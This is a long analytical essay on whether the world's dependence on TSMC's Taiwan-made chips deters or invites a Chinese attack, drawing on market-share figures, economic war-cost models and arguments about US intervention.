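# Taiwan's Silicon Shield: Does Dependence on TSMC's Chips Deter or Invite War?

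## Taiwan's chip industry and the silicon shield argument

The silicon shield is the claim that the world's need for Taiwan's computer chips deters China from attacking the island. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips in Taiwan, including nearly all the chips used to train and run leading AI systems. Supporters argue that a war would wreck China's economy and bring the United States into the fight. Critics answer that the factories give China a reason to attack, either to seize them or to keep their output from the United States.

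Taiwan is a democracy of 23 million people, about 160 kilometers off the Chinese coast. It has its own government and army, but few states recognize it as a country. The People's Republic of China has never governed the island but claims it as Chinese territory and has refused to rule out taking it by force. The United States cut official ties with Taipei in 1979 to establish them with Beijing. Since then it has mostly kept to what diplomats call strategic ambiguity, selling Taiwan arms without saying whether it would fight to defend the island. Donald Trump suggested during his 2024 campaign that Taiwan should pay for its defense, but in office he has returned to the traditional policy, according to Bloomberg Economics. In February 2026, its analysts thought that war was probably not imminent but that the risk was rising.

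### From a design to an AI accelerator

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits in layers on thin silicon discs called wafers, then cuts the wafers into chips. Many of the best-known chip companies, including Nvidia, Apple and AMD, own no fabs. They design their chips and send the designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. TSMC, the largest foundry, took a record 72.5 percent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). 蘇's *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026) ranks Samsung of South Korea next, with 5.9 percent, followed by SMIC, China's largest foundry, with 5.4 percent.

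Engineers call each generation of manufacturing process a node and name it in nanometers (nm), or billionths of a meter. A smaller number means denser circuits, although the OECD points out that names below about 14 nm are based in good part on marketing. Leading-edge chips are made on the newest and densest nodes. TSMC's 2 nm node earned its first revenue in the same quarter of 2026, while orders for AI servers kept its 3 nm and 5 nm lines full.

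An AI accelerator is a processor for the enormous volumes of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known example. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes how one comes into being:

1. Nvidia, Google, Amazon or another company designs the chip and sends the design to TSMC.
2. TSMC prints the circuits onto wafers. For the finest patterns it needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes.
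3. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that is the most expensive component of the accelerator, and ship it to TSMC.
4. TSMC joins the memory to the processor. This step is advanced packaging, and TSMC's version of it goes by the name CoWoS.

Data centers then run thousands of these accelerators together. People in the industry call the total processing power available for AI work "compute."

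In 2025, packaging and memory limited the supply of AI accelerators more than wafer production did. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory that year, but only about 12 percent of the output of 3 to 5 nm logic chips, which do the computing. Most of what TSMC makes at these nodes therefore goes into phones, PCs and other products, and a war would cut off their supply too. A new fab abroad does little for AI companies if its wafers still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

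### How much of the world's supply Taiwan makes

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking range from 62 to 97 percent. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the highest, telling the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Taiwan makes 97 percent of "high-end chips", as Hürriyet Daily News reported. "High-end" has no technical meaning, and World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* describes his number as slightly above industry estimates. *All-In on AI* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gives about 90 percent for the most advanced logic chips. The familiar 92 percent comes from a 2021 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, and Boston Consulting Group. Their later study, *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), gives 69 percent. The lowest estimate, 62 percent,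 is from Bloomberg Economics.

| Figure | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | "High-end chips" from Taiwan, with no definition | January 2026 (speech) | Bessent, in Hürriyet Daily News |
| 92% | Taiwan's share of factory capacity for logic chips below 10 nm | 2019 | Semiconductor Industry Association |
| About 90% | The most advanced logic chips, by place of manufacture | May 2026 (article) | Stimson Center |
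| 69% | Taiwan's share of factory capacity for logic chips below 10 nm | 2022 | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| 62% | Share of the world's cutting-edge logic supply that would vanish without Taiwan, from capacity data | 2024 | Bloomberg Economics |
| 72.5% | TSMC's share of foundry revenue, at all nodes and from all its fabs | Second quarter of 2026 | Focus Taiwan |
| Nearly all | Leading-edge AI accelerators from TSMC, mostly from its fabs in Taiwan | November 2026 (article) | Epoch AI |

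The estimates differ partly because some use older data. The 92 percent figure is based on data from 2019, when logic chips below 10 nm made up only 2 percent of world capacity, according to Statista. South Korea's share rose from 8 percent in the earlier trade-body study to 31 percent in the later one. *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, a 2026 book chapter by Roger Liu, still gives 90 to 92 percent, citing the US International Trade Commission.

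The choice of cut-off matters about as much. The OECD draws the line for "advanced logic" at 20 nm, and by that measure Taiwan could process 1.55 million wafers a month in September 2025, less than twice the United States' 0.84 million, while China could process 0.39 million. With the line at 10 nm, the United States had no advanced capacity in 2022. This was partly a matter of naming, since Intel's "Intel 7" process was, as Tom's Hardware explains, a rebranded 10 nm process and so fell just outside the count.

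The raw data are also imprecise. One commercial database that analysts rely on lists a single feature size for each fab, often the smallest it can produce, even if most of its wafers carry older designs. The OECD warns that such data tend to overstate capacity at the smallest nodes.

None of the capacity figures measures AI accelerators. Taiwan has 62 percent of the capacity but makes nearly all the accelerators, because TSMC manufactures the current ones for Nvidia, Google and Amazon, even though South Korea also has fabs below 10 nm. The main exception is Huawei, which US export controls (government limits on selling chips or chipmaking tools to another country) have shut out of TSMC. Its Ascend chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. For phones, computers and the wider economy, 62 percent is the most useful of these numbers, and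 Bessent's 97 percent is a talking point. For AI, "nearly all" is the most useful description of Taiwan's share.

People also mix up the company with the island, and advanced chips with chips in general. The first confusion does little harm for now, since over 90 percent of TSMC's capacity is in Taiwan, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, though TSMC's fabs in Arizona and elsewhere will slowly widen the gap between the two. The second confusion is more serious. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world’s most contested resource*, credits TSMC alone with more than half of all the world's chips, but Taiwan as a whole has about 21 percent of the world's total chipmaking capacity by the Trade Commission's count. Kumar's claim may be true of the foundry business, but it can't be true of all chips.

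### Where the idea came from

Craig Addison, a Hong Kong journalist and former editor of *Electronic Business Asia*, set out the argument in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000), published in the *International Herald Tribune* on September 29, 2000. His argument was about computers as much as chips. Taiwan was then the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, and he named the computer makers Acer and Quanta before TSMC. He argued that an attack on the island would cut off the supply of parts to IBM, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Cisco and wipe trillions of dollars off stock markets. American policy was "intentionally vague", but he thought it "highly probable" that the United States would fight because so much of its technology industry depended on Taiwan.

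By May 2001 Addison was more confident, calling American intervention "certain" in a Taipei Times article (2001) published ahead of his book *Silicon Shield: Taiwan's Protection Against Chinese Attack*. He wrote that more than 300 American chip companies without fabs bought over half their wafers from Taiwanese foundries, and that technology executives would press President George W. Bush to protect the island. The supply chain can hardly have changed much in under eight months, but Bush had said in April that the US military would protect Taiwan, and Addison took this as a sign that the president understood the economic link.

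Addison cited Kuwait as a precedent. He argued that the United States went to war with Iraq in 1991 more to protect the oil supply than to rescue Kuwait from a dictator, and that it would do the same for silicon. The comparison supports only part of his case, because a resource that others will fight for deters an attacker only if the attacker believes they will fight. Kuwait's oil may well have brought in the American army, but it did not prevent Iraq's invasion. Addison himself wrote that Saddam Hussein had expected the West not to interfere.

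The phrase spread slowly. The Taipei Times (2009) reviewed Addison's documentary, *Silicon Shield: Two Chinas, One World*. Taiwan's president Tsai Ing-wen wrote about the shield in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021, and Domino Theory, an online magazine, credits her article with making the idea popular. The Taipei Times (2022) covered a second film by Addison in the week that Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The Stimson Center now asks whether the silicon shield could become an "AI shield". AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure to share AI* (2026) reports that Taiwan presented itself at a trade show in September 2026 as a democratic and reliable supplier for the AI boom.

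Domino Theory splits the argument into two parts, either of which could hold without the other. The first is that China holds back because a war would cut off its own supply of chips. The second is that China holds back because the United States and others need the chips and might fight to keep them. Addison's 2000 article relies almost entirely on the second part and hardly mentions China's own need for chips. He expected Jiang Zemin, China's president at the time, to worry about damage to the global computer trade and the American response to it.

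Most of the experts in Domino Theory's article regard the first half of the argument, that China's need for Taiwanese chips deters it from attacking, as out of date, because export controls already keep TSMC's most advanced chips from many Chinese buyers and Beijing is working toward self-sufficiency. They may overstate this slightly, since China still got about 36 percent of its imported chips from Taiwan when the article appeared, and it would lose much more than chips in a war. A critic in the Taipei Times (2025) disputes the second half, that the United States would defend Taiwan for its chips, on the grounds that Washington has wanted to keep the island out of Communist hands since 1945, while Taiwan has been a chip power for two decades at most. This history shows that the United States had reasons to care about Taiwan before chips were at stake, though chips could still have added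 to those reasons.

### An inequality for sorting the arguments

Those who think the factories invite an attack have one of two motives in mind. The capture motive is a reason to invade in order to take over working fabs. The cut-off motive is a reason to attack or blockade in order to stop a rival from getting Taiwan's chips. A single inequality has room for both of them and for both halves of the shield. China attacks if

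**pV + pK + D − L − C > W**

where

- *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, between 0 and 1;
- *V* is the political value of unification to China's leaders;
- *K* is the value of the captured fabs;
- *D* is the gain from cutting off a rival's chips;
- *L* is China's economic loss;
- *C* is the military cost;
- *W* is the value of waiting.

This is only a way to organize the arguments. No one knows how large *V* or *W* is for the Chinese leadership, or what unit to measure them in. The terms affect one another, and each would have a different value for a blockade than for an invasion. *C* also has to include the danger that a failed invasion would pose to the Communist Party's rule.

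The first half of the shield argument is the claim that *L* is large. The second half is that American intervention would make a Chinese victory less likely (lower *p*) and the war more costly (higher *C*). The capture motive, *K*, is multiplied by *p* because it counts only if China wins. It also counts only if the fabs still work afterwards. *D*, the gain from cutting off a rival, is not multiplied by *p*, because Chinese missiles or warships could stop Taiwan's chip exports even in a war that China went on to lose.

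Solving for *p* gives the lowest chance of success at which an attack would pay:

**p > (W + L + C − D) / (V + K)**

A larger *D* lowers this threshold. If *D* were greater than *W*, *L* and *C* together, the threshold would fall below zero, and attacking would be worthwhile for China even with no hope of taking the island. This case is extreme, but it shows how far the cut-off motive differs from the capture motive, which gives China no reason to attack if it expects to lose.

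The world's dependence on Taiwan's chips gives China reasons both to hold back and to attack. The more other countries need the chips, the deeper the slump and the heavier the sanctions China would face, which raises *L*. A rival that needs the chips more would also lose more without them, which raises *D*.

*V* may outweigh all the other terms. Chien-Huei Wu, who studies supply chains at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, told Domino Theory that China would invade out of nationalism, not for TSMC. Mark Liu, when he was chairman of TSMC, said that semiconductors would neither cause an invasion nor prevent one. If they are right about China's motives, *K*, *D* and *L* are all small compared with *V* and make little difference. American intervention would still matter a great deal, because *V* is multiplied by *p*, China's chance of success. Lowering *p* by ten percentage points reduces the expected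 value of an attack by a tenth of *V*, however large *V* is. Chips could then protect Taiwan only by making the United States more likely to fight, or by making Beijing believe that it would.

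## What a war would cost China

The first half of the shield argument holds that China's economic loss from a war, *L* in the inequality above, is large enough to deter its leaders. Published estimates of that loss are all large. But a war between China and the United States would be ruinous even if Taiwan made no chips, and the silicon shield adds only the part of the loss that comes from losing the chip supply. It is also uncertain how much weight China's leaders would give to any economic loss when deciding about Taiwan.

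### Does trade prevent war?

The belief that trade prevents war is much older than the chip industry. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that commerce makes peoples depend on one another and softens their manners. Shortly before the First World War, the British writer Norman Angell argued that economic ties had made war between great powers too costly to pursue. Governments fought the war anyway, and it was as costly as he could have feared.

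The modern version of the argument is that war carries an opportunity cost, because the more two countries earn by trading, the more they give up by fighting. Realist scholars draw the opposite conclusion, that a state that relies on others for vital goods is vulnerable and may fight to end its dependence. Hu (2021), reviewing the debate, suggests that the two camps may agree only that history does not fully support either view in its simple form.

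Statistical studies also disagree about whether trade prevents war. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade (2014)* cites Barbieri, who looked at Europe from 1870 to 1938 and found fewer military conflicts where countries depended on each other a little or moderately, but more where they depended on each other heavily. It also cites Oneal and Russett, who carefully accounted for how close countries are to each other and found that trade significantly reduces conflict. These findings are correlations, and friendly countries may simply trade more and fight less.

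Ling Feng and colleagues have come closer to showing that trade itself reduces conflict. From the 1960s on, jets and air freight made trade cheaper, but mostly between countries whose sea route is long and roundabout. Goods going from Lithuania to Iraq travel 14,000 kilometers by sea and under 3,000 by air, while between Germany and Norway flying makes little difference. Politics did not decide which pairs of countries gained, so the researchers could treat the extra trade almost as an experiment. They estimated that doubling the trade between two countries lowers the probability of a militarized conflict between them by about 30 percent. Philip Luck and Christopher Meissner present the result in *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Meissner co-wrote the study, so the article is not an outside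 assessment. A 30 percent cut would turn a 10 percent risk into a 7 percent risk, which is a valuable reduction but no guarantee of peace. The estimate is also an average across pairs of countries, most of which have no quarrel like the one over Taiwan.

The political scientist Dale Copeland thinks both camps overlook expectations about future trade. *When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland, 2022) treats the crises over Ukraine and Taiwan as signs that interdependence can do only so much to keep the peace. In his theory, leaders act on the trade they expect, which may differ greatly from the trade they have now. A country that needs imports and expects to go on getting them has good reason to stay at peace. If its leaders come to expect a cut-off, the same need becomes a reason to fight before the country grows weaker. Japan, the usual example, seized the oil fields of Southeast Asia after the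 United States stopped selling it oil in 1941.

If Copeland is right, *L* is the gap between what China expects to earn in peace and what it expects to earn in war. For a Chinese leader who expected China to lose access to foreign chips and markets soon anyway, *L* would be smaller, and so would *W*, the value of waiting. The estimates that follow all measure losses relative to the trade of recent years, so they apply to a China that expects this trade to continue.

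### The Bloomberg Economics model

Bloomberg Economics examined five scenarios in its February 2026 report: a war that draws in the United States, a blockade of the island, a further rise in tensions, a continued status quo, and a lasting peace. Its analysts considered rising tensions the most likely, and war and a full blockade unlikely. They estimated how changes in chip supply, trade and financial markets would affect first-year GDP, the value of everything an economy produces.

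The analysts begin with chip supply. Without Taiwan, the world loses 31 percent of its capacity for less advanced chips, as well as the 62 percent for cutting-edge logic already mentioned. In the war scenario, China also stops exporting its own chips, which removes another 32 percent of capacity for the less advanced types. The analysts assume that factories cut their output in line with the fall in chip supply. Supply chain experts call a part like this a "golden screw", because production stops without it, however little it costs. The cuts fall directly on makers of electronics, electrical equipment, machinery, motor vehicles and other transport equipment. The analysts then use tables of what industries buy from one another to estimate the damage to these makers' suppliers, such as the metal producers that sell to carmakers.

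The analysts assume that a war would end all trade between the United States and China, and that American allies would put 50 percent tariffs on Chinese goods, with China retaliating in proportion. The tariffs stand in for every kind of economic punishment, including financial sanctions and export bans. The analysts also work out which goods would stop moving if ports in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia lost capacity.

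In the war scenario, the analysts model a jump in the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing, about as large as the one after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This seems mild for a war between the world's two largest economies, and the analysts warn that the real shock could be larger.

The table gives the main assumptions and results for the three scenarios in which relations get worse.

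| | War with the United States | Blockade | Higher tensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics | −75% outside China | −60% | – |
| Output of cars and other goods with older chips | −65% outside China | −30% | – |
| US–China trade | Stops | 50% tariffs | 25% tariffs |
| Tariffs between US allies and China | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| Jump in the VIX, in standard deviations | 5 | 2 | – |
| **China's GDP** | **−11%** | **−8.9%** | **−0.6%** |
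| US GDP | −6.6% | −3.2% | −0.2% |
| Taiwan's GDP | −40% (assumed) | −12.5% | – |
| World GDP | −9.6% | −5.3% | −0.2% |

A war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion, a bigger shock than the 2007–09 financial crisis or the Covid pandemic. South Korea would lose 23 percent of its GDP and Japan 14.7 percent, both more than China. Even the distant European Union would lose 10.9 percent, almost as much as China. Taiwan's 40 percent loss is an assumption the analysts took from other modern wars, not a result of the model.

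The totals depend most on the golden-screw assumption, that one missing chip can stop production of a whole product. It has some support from the chip shortage of 2021, when European car production fell by around 13 percent and German production by nearly 20 percent, according to *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, a 2022 analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group. But manufacturers may have stocks or find substitutes, which would make the loss smaller. The loss could also be larger if nearly every product in these industries needs some chip that only Taiwan makes, because whole industries could then stop. Bloomberg Economics puts the world's loss in that case at more than 15 percent.

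The cost also depends on how long the conflict lasts. The analysts think a war of a few months is plausible and a blockade would end well before a year was out, but for simplicity they calculate the costs of both over a full year. They expect chip stocks to run out within weeks, but a 2022 industry study found that many of the biggest American technology companies could keep going for several months. If Chinese manufacturers could too, a short war might end before the worst of the shortage.

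Bloomberg Economics has no scenario in which China invades and the United States stays out. Its estimate of an 11 percent loss for China therefore assumes American intervention, which the second half of the shield argument is supposed to establish, and allies willing to give up much of their trade with China. If the United States stayed out, trade would probably fall less and China would lose less, though the chip shortage would still do damage.

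An earlier version of the model gives an idea of how much the estimates depend on method. Bloomberg Economics' *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, published in January 2024, put China's loss in a war at 16.7 percent, America's at 6.7 percent and the world's at 10.2 percent. Two years later, the estimate for China was a third smaller, while the other two had hardly changed. This is probably partly because the newer version lets Chinese factories use the chips that China no longer exports, which leaves them only 30 percent short, far less than factories elsewhere. Both versions put China's loss in a blockade at 8.9 percent.

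### How much of the loss comes from chips

The industry study just mentioned covered only chips. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Semiconductor Industry Association hired the consulting firm McKinsey to study what would happen if companies could not get chips from Taiwan. The report stayed confidential until the New York Times reviewed a copy. According to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, the report estimated that China's output would fall by 16 percent, or $2.8 trillion, and America's by 11 percent, or $2.5 trillion.

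McKinsey thus expected China to lose more from missing chips than Bloomberg Economics now expects it to lose from an entire war. The two estimates are hard to reconcile. Biden administration officials, who encouraged the McKinsey study, wanted chip companies to move production out of Taiwan, and an alarming estimate helped their case. The study also predates the lower estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking. Bloomberg's estimate is the better guide because it is newer and its method is public, but the wide gap between the two is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

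Bloomberg Economics attributes the losses in its blockade scenario largely to the chip shortage and to a lesser extent to tariffs. It gives no separate figure for chips, but most of China's 8.9 percent loss must come from the shortage. The Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, similarly estimates that a blockade would shrink the Chinese economy by about 7 percent in the first year. However, it estimates a loss of nearly 40 percent for Taiwan, three times the Bloomberg figure.

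Rhodium Group estimated how much of the global disruption would come from chips and how much from other trade. It assumed a blockade that stops all of Taiwan's trade, without sanctions or fighting between the United States and China. Companies that rely on Taiwanese chips could lose as much as $1.6 trillion in annual revenue. Another $565 billion of Taiwan's trade would be at risk, along with $270 billion of China's trade, because banks would stop financing shipments. Chips make up about two-thirds of the total, but this is a rough figure because it combines company revenue with trade and measures activity at risk instead of lost GDP.

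In a war with the United States, chips would account for a smaller share of China's losses, because the losses from chips and trade overlap. A Chinese factory that sells to America would lose those customers whether or not it had chips. Bloomberg Economics therefore counts only the larger of the chip shock and the trade shock for each industry. Suppose a Chinese industry would lose 30 percent of its output for lack of chips and 25 percent, a figure invented for this example, from the break in trade alone. The model would record a loss of 30 percent, only 5 points more than if Taiwan made no chips. The same logic applies to every industry that both uses chips and exports.

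A war over Taiwan would cost China a great deal even if the island had no chip fabs. Logan Wright and Charlie Vest of Rhodium Group describe these losses in *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report from the German Marshall Fund, a US foreign policy foundation. They do not estimate a new total, and think it more useful to ask how the costs would affect Beijing's decisions. Exports equal about 20 percent of China's GDP and support around 13 percent of its jobs. China imports much of its food, energy and minerals by sea, and it holds $3.1 trillion of assets abroad that other governments could freeze or seize. Wright and Vest expect a major war to bring a near-total embargo by the United States and its partners, sanctions that probably reach China's central bank, and the end of Hong Kong as a global financial center.

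A war may badly damage China's economy even without sanctions. The think tank CSIS ran a series of exercises in which hedge funds, banks and multinational companies acted out their response to a crisis over Taiwan. CSIS's *Scared Strait* sums up one lesson of the exercises as "The conflict is the sanction." Once fighting began or looked imminent, investors would pull their money out so fast that the damage would, at least at first, far exceed anything financial sanctions could do.

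So chips probably account for well over half of China's loss in a long blockade without heavy sanctions. In a war with the United States, they add much less to China's loss than readers might infer from the headline number. How much less is unclear because none of these analysts has modeled the same war over a Taiwan without fabs.

### Supply chains and ordinary trade

The political scientists Phuong Pham and Melle Scholten argue in *The Chain of Peace* (2026) that trade deters war when it involves chokepoints, meaning essential goods that only one company or country can supply. They think the volume of trade is the wrong thing to measure, and point out that Russia found other buyers for its energy after 2022 with manageable disruption. An invader can take over oil wells or farmland and use them, but could not do the same with a chip industry that needs machines, software and chemicals from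 several other countries. Pham and Scholten call this arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers interlocked their shields.

Pham and Scholten's journal article *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026) examines how trade relates to whether international crises escalate. It compares ordinary trade with trade within global value chains, in which companies in several countries each do part of the work on a product. The method, qualitative comparative analysis, falls between a set of case studies and a statistical regression. Researchers code each crisis for whether, or how far, certain conditions are present, and code the outcome in the same way. They then list every combination of conditions that occurs and use logic to find the simplest ones that consistently go with the outcome. Pham and Scholten found that value chains are on the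 whole pacifying, and concluded that what countries trade matters more than how much.

The method looks for patterns, so it cannot be used to estimate how much less likely a war becomes. The patterns can also change with coding choices, such as how much shared production counts as "high". Countries that share supply chains are often already rich and on good terms, and this may be why they avoid war. Feng's team used air routes to get around the same problem. The data also start from crises, so they leave out any dispute that trade kept from becoming one.

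The weakest step in the argument is the one from past crises to Taiwan. No earlier crisis involved a product whose supply was as concentrated as that of leading-edge chips, so for Taiwan, Pham and Scholten rely on a case study, which illustrates their theory but does not test it. Much of their argument also concerns *K*, the value of captured fabs, more than *L*. If an invader could not use the fabs, China would have one less reason to attack, but it would not lose more by attacking. Its losses would come from being cut off from the rest of the supply chain, and Pham and Scholten concede that export controls have already forced China to start replacing parts of it.

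### Would the cost stop Beijing?

The main objection to the first half of the shield is that China's leaders put sovereignty above prosperity, so the value of unification, *V*, outweighs even an enormous *L*. American chip executives once assumed the opposite. At a White House briefing in 2021, according to Mickle, they asked why Xi Jinping, China's leader, would take Taiwan when it would damage his own economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine a few months later, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, told executives they might want to reconsider any doubts about "autocrats taking on water for adventures."

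Russia's invasion of Ukraine is good evidence that economic ties don't rule out war, but weaker evidence that leaders ignore the economic costs. In the conclusion to the German Marshall Fund report, Zack Cooper writes that Vladimir Putin overestimated his army. A leader who expects a quick victory will probably also expect low costs, so Putin may have cared about the cost and misjudged it. Russia was also in a stronger trading position than China would be. It sold fuel to Europe, and ESSEC Knowledge's *Economic Decoupling and National Interest* notes that Putin hoped to exploit Europe's dependence on it. China buys Taiwan's most advanced chips and has no other supplier on the same scale. IEP puts the world's losses from the war in Ukraine at under $250 billion, compared with $10 trillion for a full-scale war over Taiwan.

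David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, doubts that Taiwan's chips amount to a shield. In *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, he accepts that they discourage China from using force by making it more expensive. But he writes that China wanted Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry, and would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic consequences.

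He is probably right about that case. Bloomberg Economics also names a move toward independence as the most likely trigger for an invasion. But a declaration of independence would change *W* more than anything else. Beijing can tolerate the present situation because it keeps unification possible. If Taiwan seemed about to leave for good, waiting would be worth very little. Cost could still matter in an ordinary year, when China can wait. China has claimed the island since 1949 without invading it, so its leaders evidently do weigh something against unification. It is harder to tell whether that is economic loss or the fear of military defeat.

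A cost can matter at the margin without being decisive. The inequality gives the lowest chance of success at which an attack would pay, and a chip loss of *L*<sub>chips</sub> raises that threshold by

***L*<sub>chips</sub> / (*V* + *K*)**

If China's leaders valued unification and the fabs together at ten times the chip loss, the chance of success needed to justify an attack would rise by ten percentage points, for example from 60 to 70 percent. If they valued them at a hundred times the chip loss, it would rise by only one point, and Sacks would be right for practical purposes. The disagreement depends on this ratio, which no one outside the Chinese leadership knows.

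*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025) builds the same reasoning into a formal model of bargaining between two rival governments, whose leaders care about their people's consumption and also about things like territory and prestige. Both would be better off settling a dispute peacefully. But each side knows better than the other how badly a war would hurt it, and has a reason to understate the damage, since the side with more to lose has to make the concessions. Sometimes both understate it so much that the talks fail and they fight. A settlement becomes more likely, though never certain, the more the two countries together stand to lose. When Mayer and colleagues fitted the model to trade data from 1995 to 2020, they found that growing US–China trade had made a peaceful outcome more likely. The result depends on the assumption that leaders trade consumption off against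 prestige, which the objection denies. The model also treats every country other than the two rivals as neutral, so it can't represent a dispute in which Taiwan has a say.

Beijing's decision depends on the cost it expects, so a large *L* does not deter it if it underestimates *L*. Cooper worries that Chinese officers may not want to give Xi bad news about the army, and that Beijing may underestimate how hard Taiwan and the United States would fight. He also thinks Chinese leaders might try a limited operation because they expect they could call it off without much loss.

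Wright and Vest think that economic costs would do little to stop a major war, since Beijing would start one only after deciding to accept them. They expect the costs to matter much more in a limited operation, such as a few weeks' quarantine of Taiwan's ports, because Beijing would have less to gain politically. China also could not easily replace lost export markets with demand at home, because its property market has collapsed and its government deficits are already close to 9 percent of GDP. During the worst of the fighting, investors might take tens of billions of dollars out of the country every week. But manufacturers hold enough chips for several weeks, which is longer than Wright and Vest expect Taiwan to withstand a blockade without outside help. In a limited operation, most of the economic costs would therefore come from frightened investors and lost customers, and very little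 from a chip shortage.

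## Whether American dependence makes the United States more likely to fight

The second half of the shield argument is that China holds back because the United States might fight for Taiwan's chips. This deterrent can fail if the United States decides not to fight despite its large stake in Taiwan, or if it intends to fight but doesn't convince China that it will.

A small addition to the inequality shows how much chips could matter. Let *q* be the chance, as Beijing sees it, that the United States joins the war. China's chance of success is *p*<sub>alone</sub> if Taiwan fights alone and *p*<sub>US</sub> if the Americans fight too, so that

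***p* = (1 − *q*) × *p*<sub>alone</sub> + *q* × *p*<sub>US</sub>**

Suppose, for illustration, that China would have an 80 percent chance of success against Taiwan alone and a 40 percent chance against Taiwan and the United States together. If Beijing puts the probability of American intervention, *q*, at 50 percent, its overall chance of success, *p*, is 60 percent. If American dependence on Taiwan's chips raises *q* to 60 percent, *p* falls to 56 percent. The expected military cost, *C*, also rises with *q*.

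Chips can add little deterrence if Beijing already expects the United States to fight. McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, argues that China's military planning has factored in a likely American intervention over the past quarter-century. But armies prepare for the worst case, so this planning doesn't show that Beijing expects the United States to fight. Chips also add little if China thinks it can win before American forces arrive, because *p*<sub>US</sub> is then close to *p*<sub>alone</sub>. According to Dobell (2026), in *What a Taiwan war would mean*, the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, judges that China would aim to win in three days. The institute thinks the United States might be able to frustrate an invasion by prolonging the fight for weeks.

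### The comparison with Kuwait's oil

Kuwait, the precedent Addison cites, is probably the best-known case of the United States going to war over a place that supplied something the world needed. Iraq invaded on August 2, 1990, and an American-led coalition drove its army out by the end of February 1991. Oil was not the only motive, since President George H. W. Bush also spoke of defending a sovereign country and feared for Saudi Arabia. But it is hard to imagine the United States sending half a million troops to a region without oil.

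America's interest in Gulf oil was public knowledge well before the invasion. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter declared that the United States would use force, if necessary, against any outside power that tried to control the Persian Gulf. But his warning was meant for the Soviet Union, and about a week before the invasion the American ambassador told Saddam Hussein that Washington had no opinion on his border dispute with Kuwait. As Addison noted, Saddam expected the West to stay out. Beijing could make the same mistake about Taiwan, especially while Washington keeps to strategic ambiguity.

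The comparison with Kuwait fails most clearly on what a victory would recover, because the United States could win a war over Taiwan and still go without its chips for years. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, but the oil was still in the ground. Crews had put out the last fire by November 1991, and within about two years Kuwait was pumping roughly as much oil as before the war. A fab is much easier to ruin. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned in a 2021 report quoted by McCallion that even an uncontrolled shutdown would damage equipment that takes months or years to repair or replace. Some Americans have also proposed destroying the fabs on purpose.

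Oil was also easier to replace during the war. Saudi Arabia and other producers made up most of the lost Iraqi and Kuwaiti output within months. Permanently replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion, according to a 2021 industry estimate that McCallion cites.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, while the Pentagon estimates that China has more than 600 warheads (Madhani, Weissert and Mistreanu 2026, *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying US-China ties*).

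These differences give the United States a stronger reason than it had in 1990 to prevent an attack, but a weaker one to join the war after an attack has begun. By then the chip supply would probably have stopped, and fighting might destroy what was left of it. This is a serious problem for the shield, because deterrence requires Beijing to believe that the United States would fight even then.

The 2026 war with Iran shows that fighting can cut off supplies even when nobody destroys the source. Madhani and colleagues wrote in May that the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20 percent of the world's oil, had been effectively closed since the war began. According to the Stimson Center, the war also forced Qatar to stop producing helium, which chip fabs need.

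### What American officials have said

The clearest official statement on chips and Taiwan is in the White House's *2025 National Security Strategy*, released that December. The White House wrote that Taiwan deserves attention "partly because of Taiwan's dominance of semiconductor production", but mainly because of its location. The island gives access to the Second Island Chain, which lies farther out in the Pacific and includes Guam, and it separates Northeast from Southeast Asia. The White House therefore called deterring a conflict over Taiwan "a priority". It promised a military able to stop aggression anywhere in the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, but added that American forces "cannot, and should not have to, do this alone". It did not promise that the United States would fight.

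The Taipei Times counted eight mentions of Taiwan in the document, compared with seven in the Biden administration's strategy and three in the one from Trump's first term. The words "partly" and "mostly" are more informative than the count, because they suggest that the administration would still care about Taiwan, though perhaps somewhat less, if every advanced fab were in Arizona.

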